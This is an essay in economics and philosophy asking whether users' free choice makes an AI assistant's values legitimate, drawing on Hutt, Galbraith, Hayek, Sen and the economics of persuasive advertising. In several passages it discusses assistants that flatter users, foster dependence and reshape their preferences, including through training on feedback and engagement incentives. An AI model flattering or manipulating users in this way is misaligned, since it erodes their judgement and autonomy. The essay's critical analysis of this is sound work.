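# Consumer Sovereignty over AI Assistants: Galbraith's Dependence Effect, Adaptive Preferences and Sen's Objections

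## Consumer sovereignty and the argument from user choice

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices should have final authority over what an economy produces. Economists have used the phrase both to describe markets and to judge them. As a description, it means that production in a market economy follows what people buy. As a standard, it means that production ought to follow what people want, so an economy should be judged by how well it serves its consumers. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is the sole end of production, but Rothenberg (1968), in *Consumer Sovereignty*, credits the name to the economist William Harold Hutt, who used it in *Economists and the Public* (1936).

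An AI assistant is a product with something like values. It gives advice, declines some requests, and defers to the user or disagrees with her, all in fairly settled ways. Its developer therefore faces the question of what justifies giving it these values rather than others, which the maker of a kettle can mostly ignore. One answer extends consumer sovereignty to AI assistants, holding that an assistant's values are legitimate if users freely choose it. Legitimate here means that the developer has the right to build the assistant that way and that nobody has a sound complaint that it built in the wrong values. Hutt and his contemporaries had no such product in mind and did not make this argument.

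Suppose Ruth has worked in a hospital's accounts office for nine years and is thinking of resigning with no other job to go to. She asks two AI assistants for advice. One asks how many months her savings would last and points out that nearly all her complaints began when a new manager arrived in the spring. The other says that she clearly knows her own mind and that leaving takes courage. Ruth prefers the agreeable assistant, subscribes to it and stops using the frank one. Was that choice good for her, and does it settle whether the agreeable assistant ought to behave as it does?

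### Welfare and authority

Defenders of consumer sovereignty have often treated two different claims as one. The welfare claim is that following people's choices makes them better off. The authority claim is that people have the right to decide, whether or not they decide well.

Economic theory usually includes the welfare claim, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. Waldfogel (2004) remarked that economists' default belief in consumer sovereignty rested mainly on theory, while researchers on the border of economics and psychology had documented many settings in which people decide unreliably. He looked for evidence supporting consumer sovereignty in a deliberately simple setting, comparing people's own purchases with the gifts they received. Their own purchases gave them between 10 and 18 percent more value per dollar spent. That is decent evidence that people choose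 better for themselves than others choose for them. But a buyer who knows her own taste in sweaters may know much less about which of two advisers will serve her better in a one-time decision.

Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that Hutt paid only passing attention to consumer welfare and market efficiency, and that his real subject was the exercise of power in a free society. Hutt's definition supports this. He wrote that the consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he has not handed over to political institutions, for authoritarian use, the power he can exercise by demanding goods or refraining from demanding them. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, reads this as a reworking of John Stuart Mill, who had defended the individual's sovereignty over himself against social pressure.

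Hutt argued that liberty and tolerance matter more than good taste, and that neither economists nor philosophers are in a position to grade the results of other people's valuations. He did not claim that consumers know best. He granted that other people shape our tastes, sometimes deliberately, and he thought the popular taste of his day appalling. Frederic Benham, who taught at the London School of Economics in the same years, took a similar view of advertising. In a 1938 textbook quoted by Desmarais-Tremblay, he argued that a monarch remains a monarch even when slaves advise and cajole him.

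The word "sovereignty" invites a comparison with voting, which the American economist Frank Fetter had already made in 1905 when he called the market a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote. Fellner and Spash (2014) object in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* that this gives the richest buyers millions of votes, rather than the one vote each person has in an election. Hutt recognised the problem and wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to bring consumers closer to an equal say. A critic in The Spectator (1936) was not persuaded and took the whole doctrine to mean the freedom of the consumer to spend his money income as he pleases. Similarly, a hospital that buys access to an AI assistant for ten thousand employees has more influence on the developer than Ruth does with her one subscription.

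The distinction between the claims matters because an objection can defeat one without defeating the other. If the agreeable assistant encourages Ruth to resign and she comes to regret it, the welfare claim has failed in her case, but she can still reply that it was her job and her mistake to make.

### Revealed preference

Anyone who wants production to follow people's wants needs a way to find out what those wants are. The economists who founded modern consumer theory in the 1870s spoke of utility as felt pleasure, which nobody can observe in another person. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes how their successors moved away from this view. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s kept the word "utility" but used it only to mean a ranking of better and worse, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start from choices alone. A revealed preference, in the sense that grew out of his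 work, is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses, rather than from what she says or what benefits her.

The inference depends on consistency. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if someone picks x when she could have had y, she never picks y and leaves x from any set of options that contains both. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the philosophy of economics, explains that if her choices meet this condition, they match a ranking of the options that is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). The options she picks from any set are exactly the top-ranked ones in that set, so she acts as if she used the ranking to choose the best option available. The proof relies on her choices from every pair and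 every trio of options, and no company observes that many of a user's choices.

Sensible people can violate the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, gives the example of a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who hurries home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the visitor's opinion of the household has changed. Similarly, Ruth might choose an agreeable assistant over a frank one. If she is then also offered a third that praises every plan in nearly the same words, she may realize that she has been enjoying the praise and switch to the frank one.

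False beliefs are a bigger problem than inconsistency for inferring preferences from choices. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, when he could elope with her. If choice defined preference, he would prefer death to eloping with her, which he does not. The chapter concludes that economists need a notion of preference as a state of mind, which leads to choices only in combination with beliefs. Ruth's subscription shows that she prefers encouragement to scrutiny only if she knows that this is the difference between the two assistants. If she thinks the agreeable one is better informed, she wants good information and is mistaken about where to get it.

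Choices also can't reveal a preference for an option that nobody offers. An assistant that was blunt about money and gentle about everything else might suit Ruth better than either of the two she tried, but if no developer sells one, sales records can't show that she wanted it. Economists sometimes try to get around this problem by asking what a person would choose if she had the option, but a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than the preference it was meant to replace.

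### How an assistant gets its values, and where users choose

Developers give an assistant its values in several ways. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it picks up the patterns in which people argue, console, flatter and advise. Training on human feedback then adjusts the model towards responses that people, or a model trained to predict people's ratings, score highly. In the usual arrangement, a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many such verdicts the developer fits a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula links scores to verdicts:

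probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means A should win about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Many developers also write principles for the assistant and train it to give answers that fit them.

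The reward model applies revealed preference, since it infers a scale of better and worse from choices between pairs of responses. However, the scale usually pools the judgments of many people who disagree. Rothenberg pointed out that consumer sovereignty contains no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and that any such rule has to come from a further ethical principle. Anyone who fits a reward model has to adopt such a rule, even if it is only to count every judgment equally. In addition, many of the raters are paid workers who will never have to live with the consequences of the advice.

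Users make three kinds of choices that influence assistants. They choose which assistant to use, and their choice brings revenue to its developer. They choose settings and instructions, so Ruth could tell the frank assistant to be kinder or the agreeable one to argue with her, within the developer's limits. They also choose which answers to rate well, by clicking an approval button or picking one of two drafts, which gives them some influence over later versions if the developer trains on those ratings. Ruth's instructions change only her own conversations, but a rating used in training also helps shape the answers strangers receive, including some who are far less able to afford to resign than she is.

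The existence of a market does not by itself amount to consumer sovereignty. Rothenberg distinguished consumer sovereignty from freedom of choice, by which he meant letting people make whatever voluntary trades they wish with what they own. Either can exist without the other. A central planner could use a questionnaire to find out what people want and then produce it without a market. Another planner could set the goals of production himself and let people buy the results as they pleased. Training AI assistants on human feedback looks like the questionnaire, while a developer that sets an assistant's principles in-house and then sells subscriptions looks more like the second planner. In that second arrangement, Ruth can choose among the products but has little say over what they are like.

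In another of Rothenberg's examples, a television viewer may believe that he votes for programmes by watching them, when the sponsor is responding to sales of its own product. The viewer has influence only to the extent that watching and buying go together. Users of a free assistant funded by advertising are in much the same position.

### The argument in four premises

Here is the argument from user choice, set out so that each step can take its own objections:

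1. Users choose freely among assistants.
2. Their choices reveal their preferences.
3. Those preferences are their own and do not depend on the product.
4. Satisfying such preferences, within limits on harm to others, makes the assistant's values legitimate.

It follows that an assistant which users choose has legitimate values, so long as it stays within the limits.

Besides the absence of force, Premise 1 requires that there be several assistants that really differ, and that users can tell them apart and switch easily. Rothenberg listed the conditions under which "let the buyer beware" is a reasonable policy: adequate information is easy to get, competition is strong enough to drive out inferior brands, and an occasional mistake does little damage, so that buyers can learn by trial and error. He thought that surgery and buying a house did not meet these conditions because a single error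 could be ruinous. Choosing an assistant to help with recipes easily meets them. Choosing one to consult about a resignation is more like surgery, since Ruth may learn which adviser was better only after she has left.

The limit in premise 4 comes from the same tradition. An assistant that helped a user defraud his neighbours would gain no legitimacy from satisfying his preference. Rothenberg treated such cases as part of consumer sovereignty itself, because the neighbours are consumers whose wants also count. He admitted that weighing one person's wants against another's is hard in general, and noted that public policy had mostly avoided the problem by forbidding only acts that seriously harm others. The ratings that shape a stranger's advice are a difficult case because their effect on others is real but small and spread over many people.

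A liberal idea about authority supports premise 4. People disagree about how to live even after honest argument, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Some put security first, others adventure, family or faith. Liberal neutrality is the view that no authority should rank these ideas of the good and impose its ranking on citizens who reject it. In Hutt's version, we must be prepared to tolerate tastes we cannot approve of. A developer that withdrew the encouraging assistant because it decided frankness was better for people would be ranking ways of life for customers who had never asked it to. If users choose for themselves, no one has to make that ranking.

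This is a serious reason, but it justifies less than it first appears to. Philosophers developed the idea of neutrality mainly for states, which can compel people. A developer cannot compel Ruth to subscribe, and a newspaper or a church may hold firm views about the good life without wronging its readers or members. An assistant also needs some default manner before anyone uses it, so somebody at the company has already made a judgement about tone. Neutrality is a good reason to leave the decision with Ruth, but concluding that whatever she picks has legitimate values requires a further step, which premise 4 supplies.

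The premise that satisfying users' preferences confers legitimacy also has two readings, which match the two claims that opened the discussion. On the welfare reading, satisfying the preferences confers legitimacy because it does users good. On the authority reading, it does so because the decision is theirs. Premise 3 matters on both readings, though more directly on the welfare one. The authority reading seems easier to defend, since it applies even to bad decisions like Ruth's. Hutt held something like it while conceding that other people mould our tastes, which suggests that it doesn't need premise 3. But Rothenberg, who was friendly to consumer sovereignty, thought the principle much weaker if wants were volatile and easy to manipulate from outside, since it might then be more efficient to produce whatever is cheap to make and persuade people that they want it. Benham's monarch remains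 a monarch when his servants flatter him, but if they can also decide what he will wish for tomorrow, it is hard to see what authority he has.

Economists and philosophers who object to consumer sovereignty dispute different premises. Amartya Sen's criticisms mainly challenge premise 2, because people choose for reasons other than what they prefer or what benefits them, and premise 4, because satisfying a preference is not the same as making someone's life go well. His idea of capability, a person's real freedom to achieve what she has reason to value, also raises a doubt about premise 1, since a choice between two assistants may give little real freedom to someone with nobody else to ask. Jon Elster, Sen and Martha Nussbaum have all written about adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to a limited set of options. Such preferences count against premise 3, and also against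 premise 4 when people have come to want less. Ruth, for example, might be content with encouragement because she stopped expecting serious advice years ago.

John Kenneth Galbraith objected to premise 3. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that the usual economic model takes preferences as given, meaning that they are stable and in place before the person chooses. Galbraith denied that this holds in a rich society, where he thought wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. He called this the dependence effect. In Ruth's case, the worry is that she may have acquired her taste for agreement from the assistant, over some months of having it agree with her, rather than finding an assistant to match a taste she had already settled on.

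## Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) asked why a country as rich as the United States still treated higher output as its most urgent task. He was a Harvard economist who had been one of the government's chief price controllers during the Second World War. He complained that Americans were buying more and more private goods while putting up with poor schools and filthy streets, and that economists had given them a bad reason to carry on. He wrote about ordinary consumer goods such as cars, detergents and breakfast cereals. He did not discuss products that give advice, so any conclusion about Ruth's assistant extends his argument.

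### Galbraith's argument

Diminishing marginal utility means that the more of something a person has, the less she gains from one more unit. When bread was scarce in early nineteenth-century England, an extra loaf could prolong a life, while in a rich country hardly anyone would notice it. People also tend to buy the important things first, so each rise in income goes on something less important than the last. Galbraith thought this should have led economists to care less about growth as countries became richer.

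Galbraith argued that economists avoided that conclusion with two assumptions. The first was that nobody can show that wants become less urgent as people grow richer. A man who once wanted a leaking roof fixed and now wants a pair of loafers has changed in the meantime, and on this view there is no common scale for comparing the two wants. The second was that wants originate in the consumer, or at least that economists can take them as given without asking where they came from.

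Galbraith found the claim about urgency contrary to common sense but admitted that he could not disprove it, so he attacked the assumption about origins. In steps, his argument is:

1. More production is worth having because it satisfies urgent wants.
2. In an affluent society, much of that production also creates the wants it satisfies.
3. Satisfying a want cannot justify the process that created it.
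4. Therefore the urgency of these wants cannot justify the production.

Galbraith claimed that production creates a substantial part of people's wants, though not all of them. This was enough for his argument, because he was asking whether producing more would do any good, and he thought the additional output went largely to wants that production had created.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, we should be glad when someone finds him what he wants. But if he raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater efforts, he would do better to get rid of some demons than to keep buying.

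Galbraith granted that wants can have bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins and that one could still make an admirable case for satisfying them. He objected to crediting production with satisfying wants that the same process had created. He compared people who praise such production to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel it is turning itself.

In Galbraith's harshest image, a charitable man collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians urgently need those beds, but nobody would credit the doctor for treating them. The image shows that whoever creates a need earns no credit for meeting it, even when the need is urgent. This is the most defensible version of Galbraith's argument.

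Galbraith often defended a weaker version as well, that created wants are not urgent. He argued that a hungry man never needs to be told he wants food, so a want that advertising can produce can't matter much. This doesn't follow, because people can be unaware of serious needs. A woman with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and have no wish for treatment until a poster persuades her to get it checked, yet her need is at least as serious as that of someone who has missed a meal.

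### How production creates wants

Galbraith argued that production creates wants passively, through emulation, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. In emulation, people come to want what their neighbours buy. He drew on the economist James Duesenberry, who held that a society that prizes a high standard of living gives people a drive to acquire better goods, and that this drive may be stronger than the needs those goods are supposed to meet. Galbraith added that such a society judges people by what they own, so as output rises, each person has to own more to keep the same standing. The central function of advertising and salesmanship, in his view, is to create desires that did not exist before. In a later edition he put American spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he noted that not all of it went on creating wants.

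The dependence effect covers both routes, and both could plausibly occur with AI assistants. Ruth's colleagues might all start running difficult emails past an assistant, until she feels unprepared sending one without doing the same. Or the assistant might end each conversation by suggesting that she check in again tomorrow.

Galbraith concluded that we can no longer assume welfare is greater when output is higher. "It may be the same," he wrote. He gave no figures, but an example shows what he meant. Suppose a country produces 50 units of goods and its people want 100. Output then doubles, and the table gives three possibilities for what happens to wants.

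| | Output | Wants | Share of wants satisfied | Wants left unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Output doubles, wants stay put | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Output doubles, wants rise by half | 100 | 150 | 67% | 50 |
| Output doubles, wants double | 100 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

If growth creates no new wants, people end up with everything they want. If wants double along with output, the country still satisfies half of them. Satisfied wants rise from 50 to 100, but so do unsatisfied wants, so whether people are as well off as before depends on what we count. Galbraith's word "may" fits this uncertainty, since he needed to show only that a rise in output is not by itself evidence of a rise in welfare.

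A developer's usage figures have the same weakness. If Ruth used to want a second opinion on two decisions a month and now wants one on twenty, the company's records will show twenty answered requests, but not whether she is better off than when she made the other eighteen decisions on her own.

### The revised sequence

Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, explained why large firms try to influence what people want. A car maker commits money and engineers to a model years before it sells one. It can keep its prices steady, but that is little use if nobody buys, so it also needs some control over how much people buy. Galbraith called the textbook account, in which instructions flow from the consumer to the market and then to the producer, the accepted sequence. In his revised sequence, the firm manages the behaviour of the people it is supposed to serve. The economist William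 Dugger, in the encyclopedia entry *Want Creation*, describes the difference as one of direction, with information about what to want now also travelling from producers to consumers.

Advertising was only part of this management. Firms also designed products, packaging and yearly model changes to supply selling points. When sales slipped, a firm changed its methods or its product and tested the results until customers responded, and its rivals then did the same. The firm did not need to understand why the change worked. Galbraith thought television was indispensable because it held people's attention without effort and reached those who could not or would not read.

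Galbraith qualified this claim. He wrote that the two sequences exist side by side, like the two directions of a reversible chemical reaction, and that the accepted one still prevails outside the large corporations. Consumers sometimes resist persuasion, as they did with the Edsel, a Ford car that famously failed. He also held that demand management works on consumers as a group, and that any individual with will and determination can escape it.

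The evidence for the revised sequence is mixed. In his Econlib profile of Galbraith, David Henderson points out that General Motors, one of Galbraith's favourite examples, had about half the American car market when the book appeared and less than half of that share by 2005. This is strong evidence that being large does not let a firm keep its customers whatever it makes. It is weaker evidence that producers do not shape wants, because the customers who left mostly bought other cars, and Galbraith had argued that the combined effort of all the car makers kept people spending on cars. Economists have found evidence both that advertising raises total consumption and that it merely follows it.

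Galbraith's own example can also be read in two ways. He opened his chapter on managing demand with a magazine's description of Bristol-Myers, a maker of drugs and toiletries, which began with extensive consumer testing and then asked its laboratories for a product to match. He took this as a sign that the company was managing demand. A defender of consumer sovereignty could say that the company was finding out what people want before making anything. Testing alone doesn't show which reading is right, since a firm can use it to find out what people already want or which wants are easiest to create. The same is true when an AI developer tries two versions of an assistant on its users and keeps the more popular one.

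The revised sequence bears on the authority claim as well as on welfare. Businesses had long resisted regulation in the name of the consumer's freedom to choose. Galbraith replied that if sellers manage buyers, the freedom such arguments protect is the seller's freedom to manage. That goes too far if the management is only partial, as he said it was. Suppose a friend has used flattery to half persuade Ruth to resign. The decision is still hers, and her employer has no right to make it for her. But the friend can't defend the flattery by appealing to her right to decide, and a developer can't defend an assistant's flattery by appealing to the user's right to decide.

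### Hayek's reply

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek answered *The Affluent Society* in the Southern Economic Journal in April 1961, in an article reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He accepted that most wants do not arise spontaneously. Our innate wants, he wrote, are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn to desire everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he called it a complete non sequitur to conclude that these learned wants are unimportant. By that reasoning, he said, the whole cultural achievement of humankind would be unimportant too.

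Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, so production created the want in exactly Galbraith's sense. Hayek did not originate his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow, but he thought it absurd to conclude that it mattered less for that reason. Schools deliberately teach the young to like literature, and even employ writers to help. Hayek asked whether this was reprehensible, and whether a pupil's love of poetry was worth nothing because a teacher had contrived it.

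Hayek treated the desire for status in a similar way. In Europe, he recalled, some people used to go short of food to keep up a respectable appearance. We might think them misguided, but their choice does not show that they had more income than they could use wisely, or that the needs they sacrificed were unimportant. He suspected that Galbraith's real purpose was to justify coercion, by which he meant using the state to make people spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

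Hayek is clearly right about the weaker version of Galbraith's argument. Galbraith wrote that urgent wants must be original with the individual, and hardly any want that makes life interesting meets that condition. The literature example also counts against the stronger version. Reading creates a taste for reading, a loop as much as the squirrel's wheel is, yet few people think novels therefore lack a justification.

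Galbraith has an answer, though defenders of consumer sovereignty can't easily use it. We usually defend teaching poetry by saying that poetry is worth knowing, or that it enlarges the lives of people who can read it. The fact that pupils come to want poems and then get them adds little to this defence, since a school that taught children to crave a particular brand of sweets could claim the same. The defence therefore depends on judging the value of poetry, and Hutt wanted consumers to rule partly so that nobody would have to judge the value of what they chose. A developer that has given its users a taste for agreement may be able to defend its assistant by arguing that agreement is good for them, but it can't use the number of subscribers as a substitute for that argument.

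### Influencing wants and determining them

The other half of Hayek's article concerns what producers can do. He thought vague wording made Galbraith's argument seem more plausible. Saying that wants are "dependent on" production, or are its "fruit", implies that producers determine them. Hayek agreed that producers influence wants, and that each tries to persuade consumers to like what it sells. But he argued that the result depends on what all the other producers do and on many other influences. Together, the producers' uncoordinated efforts are only one element of the environment that shapes people's tastes, and every consumer can still choose among the competing offers.

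He then conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if the producer could "deliberately determine what the consumers will want". But he added that producers could not do this and that nobody had made the claim credible.

Hayek's brief concession is significant because it implies that the origin of a want sometimes matters. If it never did, a want that a producer had deliberately determined would be as good as any other, and Galbraith's conclusions would have no validity even then. Hayek did not say why some origins matter, but a natural explanation is that a want controlled by one interested party no longer gives us an independent check on that party. Rothenberg's worry about producers who make whatever is cheap and persuade people to want it has the same basis.

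Determination is also a stricter condition than Galbraith needed. Suppose half of all users would come to prefer an agreeable adviser anyway, and using a certain assistant for a year raises that figure to 70 percent. The assistant has not determined what any particular user wants, since 30 percent resist it and 50 percent would have had the preference anyway. But among a million users, it has produced a net increase of 200,000 people who prefer what it offers. No one, including Ruth, can tell whether she is one of them. The total matters to a company planning its sales, and it should matter to anyone who treats it as evidence that the assistant's values are legitimate.

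Another objection to Galbraith is that consumers are not pawns and firms cannot create wants in them without their consent. Dutt (2008) lists it among the standard criticisms in *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*. But it is hard to say what consumers consent to. Ruth agrees to every conversation she has with the assistant, but it doesn't follow that she agreed to become someone who finds it hard to decide anything without one.

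### Informing, cultivating and creating

Galbraith and Hayek both apply the idea of creating wants to very different things a producer may do, and some of their disagreement comes from this.

Informing someone of an option changes what she believes about how to get something she already wants. Suppose Ruth wants to get away from her new manager, and an assistant tells her that the hospital's payroll office has a vacancy. She now wants to apply, but this new want depends on an aim she already had and will disappear if the vacancy turns out not to exist. Galbraith exempted advertising of this kind, such as classified notices and department store displays, but thought it a small part of all advertising, since hardly anyone needs to be told that a tobacco company sells cigarettes.

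Cultivating a taste develops someone's ability to perceive or enjoy something, so that she can judge it for herself. A pupil who has learned to read poetry may come to dislike the poems her teacher chose. If the frank assistant keeps asking Ruth how she knows her claims are true, she may start to enjoy having her plans tested, and may then notice weaknesses in the assistant's advice. Hayek's examples from literature and education are mostly of this kind.

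In the narrower sense that should worry us, creating a want means giving someone a desire, often for what the producer sells, without improving her ability to judge whether the desire is worth having. If months of praise leave Ruth uneasy about any decision the assistant hasn't praised, she has acquired a need without learning anything. The boundaries between informing people, cultivating their tastes and creating wants are not sharp. A wine merchant who holds free tastings informs his customers about his stock and cultivates their palates, but he may also leave some of them drinking more than they would like.

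In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington proposed a test for when an induced desire is a person's own. He started from Hayek's point that we get most of our desires from culture, and added that a desire can be new and still be ours, as his liking for the composer Erik Satie was when it first struck him. The test uses Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's other desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that desire, so it is not fully his own. Arrington thought most desires that come from advertising pass the test, because we accept them and buy the same product again without regret.

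Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of deciding. His objection concerns how a desire arises, so it can apply even to a desire the person is happy to have. Arrington's test also seems to me less reliable for an assistant than for a steak sauce, because an assistant, unlike a sauce, can shape the second-order desire that the test uses as a check. It can tell Ruth that wanting encouragement is healthy and that her critical friends are holding her back.

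### Hayek's condition applied to AI assistants

Hayek's concession was about whether particular producers can deliberately determine the wants of particular consumers. Neither side claimed that they could do this for cars and detergents. Hayek denied it outright, and by 1967 Galbraith had said that demand management worked on consumers as a mass and left determined individuals free to escape it. AI assistants reopen the questions of how much one product shapes one person, whether that influence is deliberate, and whether anything offsets it.

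There are good reasons to expect an assistant to influence each person more than an advertisement did. A television commercial was the same for everyone who saw it, whereas an assistant replies to one user, may remember what she told it months ago, and can change its approach when she hesitates. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that human-like cues and long-lasting interactions may make users emotionally dependent, which could impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is a hypothesis, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the risk. They have to assign different assistants to similar people, because people who already like agreement tend to seek out agreeable assistants.

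*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a related point about the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. The theorem shows that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The paper adds a qualification about autonomy, and its version reduces to the standard theorem if every AI system is only a tool and the other assumptions hold. A system counts as more than a tool if it chooses on someone's behalf or affects others by shaping how they form their preferences. Economists could answer that manipulation is a familiar kind of market failure. The paper accepts that the mechanisms are familiar but argues that advanced AI changes how widespread and large they are.

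It is harder to say whether the influence is deliberate, because a developer can produce it without planning to. Suppose that agreeing with users makes them fonder of agreement, and that they then rate agreeable answers more highly. Training on human feedback will favour agreement more and more, even if nobody at the company decided to change what users want. This would be an influence incentive, a reward in a system's training objective for changing the user instead of only serving her. Commercial motives can push in the same direction. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) observes that companies have a financial reason to maximise engagement with their chatbots, particularly as they bring advertising into AI assistants, and that chatbots may end up emotionally manipulating users into spending more time with them.

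Intention makes little difference to Galbraith's argument, since he counted passive emulation as part of the dependence effect. It matters more for blame, though some cases are intermediate. A company may discover in its own data that its assistant is shaping users' wants, and leave the training unchanged because subscriptions are rising. It did not set out to shape those wants, but it is now doing so knowingly, and I think that is close enough to deliberate for Hayek's purposes.

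Hayek relied on rival producers and other consumers to offset the power of any one producer. Whether competition among developers does this for AI assistants depends on how much their products really differ. Hayek gave other consumers more weight, writing that even if each person were exposed to pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of her fellows would soon offset the harm. This is plausible for cars, because people see what their neighbours drive and hear their complaints. Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, so Ruth has little chance to see how anyone else's assistant would have answered her.

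Hayek's own description raises a further problem. He explained that once producers have swayed some consumers, those consumers' example influences the rest. That offsets a producer's influence only if the other consumers have been under different influences. If they have all used the same product, their example spreads its effect, as in Galbraith's passive route. Ruth's sister might tell her to stay in her job until she has another offer. But if her sister has spent the past year talking to the same agreeable assistant, she may be just as likely to say that leaving takes courage.

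## Judging welfare when a product changes its user's preferences

Suppose the assistant has changed what Ruth wants. In January flattery made her uncomfortable, but by December she prefers advisers who agree with her and is pleased with the one she has. The year was good for her if we judge it by her December preferences, but not if we judge it by her January ones. Asking her what she wants doesn't settle whether it was good for her, because we still have to decide which preferences to use.

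Economists faced this problem when they tried to work out whether advertising benefits consumers, and AI researchers faced it when they asked what a system should aim at if it can influence the person it serves. Anyone who makes the argument from user choice needs an answer when its last premise rests on welfare, because they can't say that satisfying Ruth's preferences benefits her without first deciding which preferences to count.

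### Old tastes and new tastes

Suppose a jacket costs a company 6 to make, and the company offers it to everyone for 10. Tom would pay 8 at most, so he doesn't buy one. The company then spends 3 on adverts aimed at Tom. Afterwards he would pay up to 12, so he buys one.

| | By Tom's old tastes | By Tom's new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the jacket to Tom | 8 | 12 |
| Tom's gain after paying 10 | −2 | +2 |
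| Company's profit (10 − 6 − 3) | +1 | +1 |
| Total surplus | −1 | +3 |

Without the adverts, Tom would have bought nothing, and the total would have been zero by either standard. So the adverts lowered the total by 1 if we use his preferences from before he saw them, and raised it by 3 if we use his preferences from afterwards.

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, credits the first analysis of this kind to Dorothea Braithwaite, who in 1928 judged welfare by the tastes people had before the advertising. She argued that advertising distorts consumption because people buy extra units for more than those units are truly worth to them. Her conclusion depends largely on treating the old tastes as the measure of true worth. One reason to do so is that the seller did not create them, which was what mattered to Galbraith. But they may be the tastes of someone who has not yet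 learned to enjoy the product, like Hayek's reader before he opened his first novel. The new tastes belong to the person who will use the product, but the company paid to produce them.

Economists still use both standards. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, call them ex-ante and ex-post welfare. They introduce the ex-ante measure with Galbraith's line that urgent wants must originate with the individual, and say that it fits the view of advertising as manipulation. The ex-post measure fits the view that advertising makes the product more valuable to the buyer. They derive results for both and let readers choose between the measures according to how they interpret advertising.

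Neither measure can show whether the change was good for Tom. He didn't buy before the adverts, so his old valuation must have been below the price. He bought afterwards, so his new valuation must be at least the price. Anyone whom an advert turns into a buyer therefore loses by his old tastes and doesn't lose by his new ones, whether he has bought a useless gadget or the first novel he ever loved. A developer relies on the same arithmetic when it points to contented subscribers who saw no use for an assistant until they had one. They are still paying, so they must now value it at no less than its price.

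### Where both standards give the same answer

The two standards can agree when a seller uses advertising to raise its price. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, studied advertising that changes tastes and concluded that markets supply too much of it, even when they judged welfare by the new tastes and included the seller's profits.

Another customer, Nina, shows why. She would pay 11 for a jacket and already buys one at 10. The company spends 3 on adverts that raise her valuation to 15, then raises the price to 14. Its profit on her goes from 4 to 5, so the adverts were profitable. But Nina still has one jacket and now pays 4 more for it. Since the company gains only 1, their combined loss is 3, which is the cost of the adverts. This holds whether we value the jacket at 11 or at 15, provided we use the same figure before and after.

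For a small increase in advertising, Bagwell's account of the argument gives a general formula:

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (quantity sold before × rise in price)

For Nina this is 1 − (1 × 4) = −3. The company counts the higher price as income, but for the company and Nina together it is only a transfer. An advert that raises prices can therefore be profitable for the seller and still leave buyers and seller worse off overall. The formula is nearly the same under both standards because a small campaign brings in few new buyers, and those few were already close to indifferent. Tom's valuation rose by half, which is why the two standards give opposite results for him. The choice of which tastes to use matters mostly when the change is large.

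Some economists objected to using one standard throughout, and argued that we should judge Nina's position before the adverts by her old tastes and her position afterwards by her new ones. She then gains 1 in each case (11 − 10 and 15 − 14), and the company's extra profit of 1 is a net benefit to society. This seems right if the adverts made the jacket more enjoyable to wear, but wrong if they only made her more anxious to own one. This approach also assumes that a unit of satisfaction before the change is worth the same as a unit after it, which no purchase could show.

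Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on Dixit and Norman's paper, identified another gap. Their analysis assumed that, before the advertising, the goods already belonged to the people who would value them most afterwards. This is usually false when there is more than one consumer. An advert may lead someone who had never considered a jacket to value it more than half the people who own one do, and the original analysis leaves out the gain from that person getting one. Bagwell adds that the evidence on whether advertising raises prices is mixed.

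In Dai and Koh's model, the persuader can treat each customer differently, which they say can be done through conversations with large language models, among other ways. In their opening example, customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and persuading a customer costs more the further her valuation has to move. Without advertising, a monopolist charges 0.50 and total consumer surplus is 0.125. If the seller has to raise every valuation by the same amount, the price rises to about 0.57. If it can target customers individually, it charges about 0.82, raises many of the lower valuations to exactly that price, and spends nothing on customers who would have paid it anyway.

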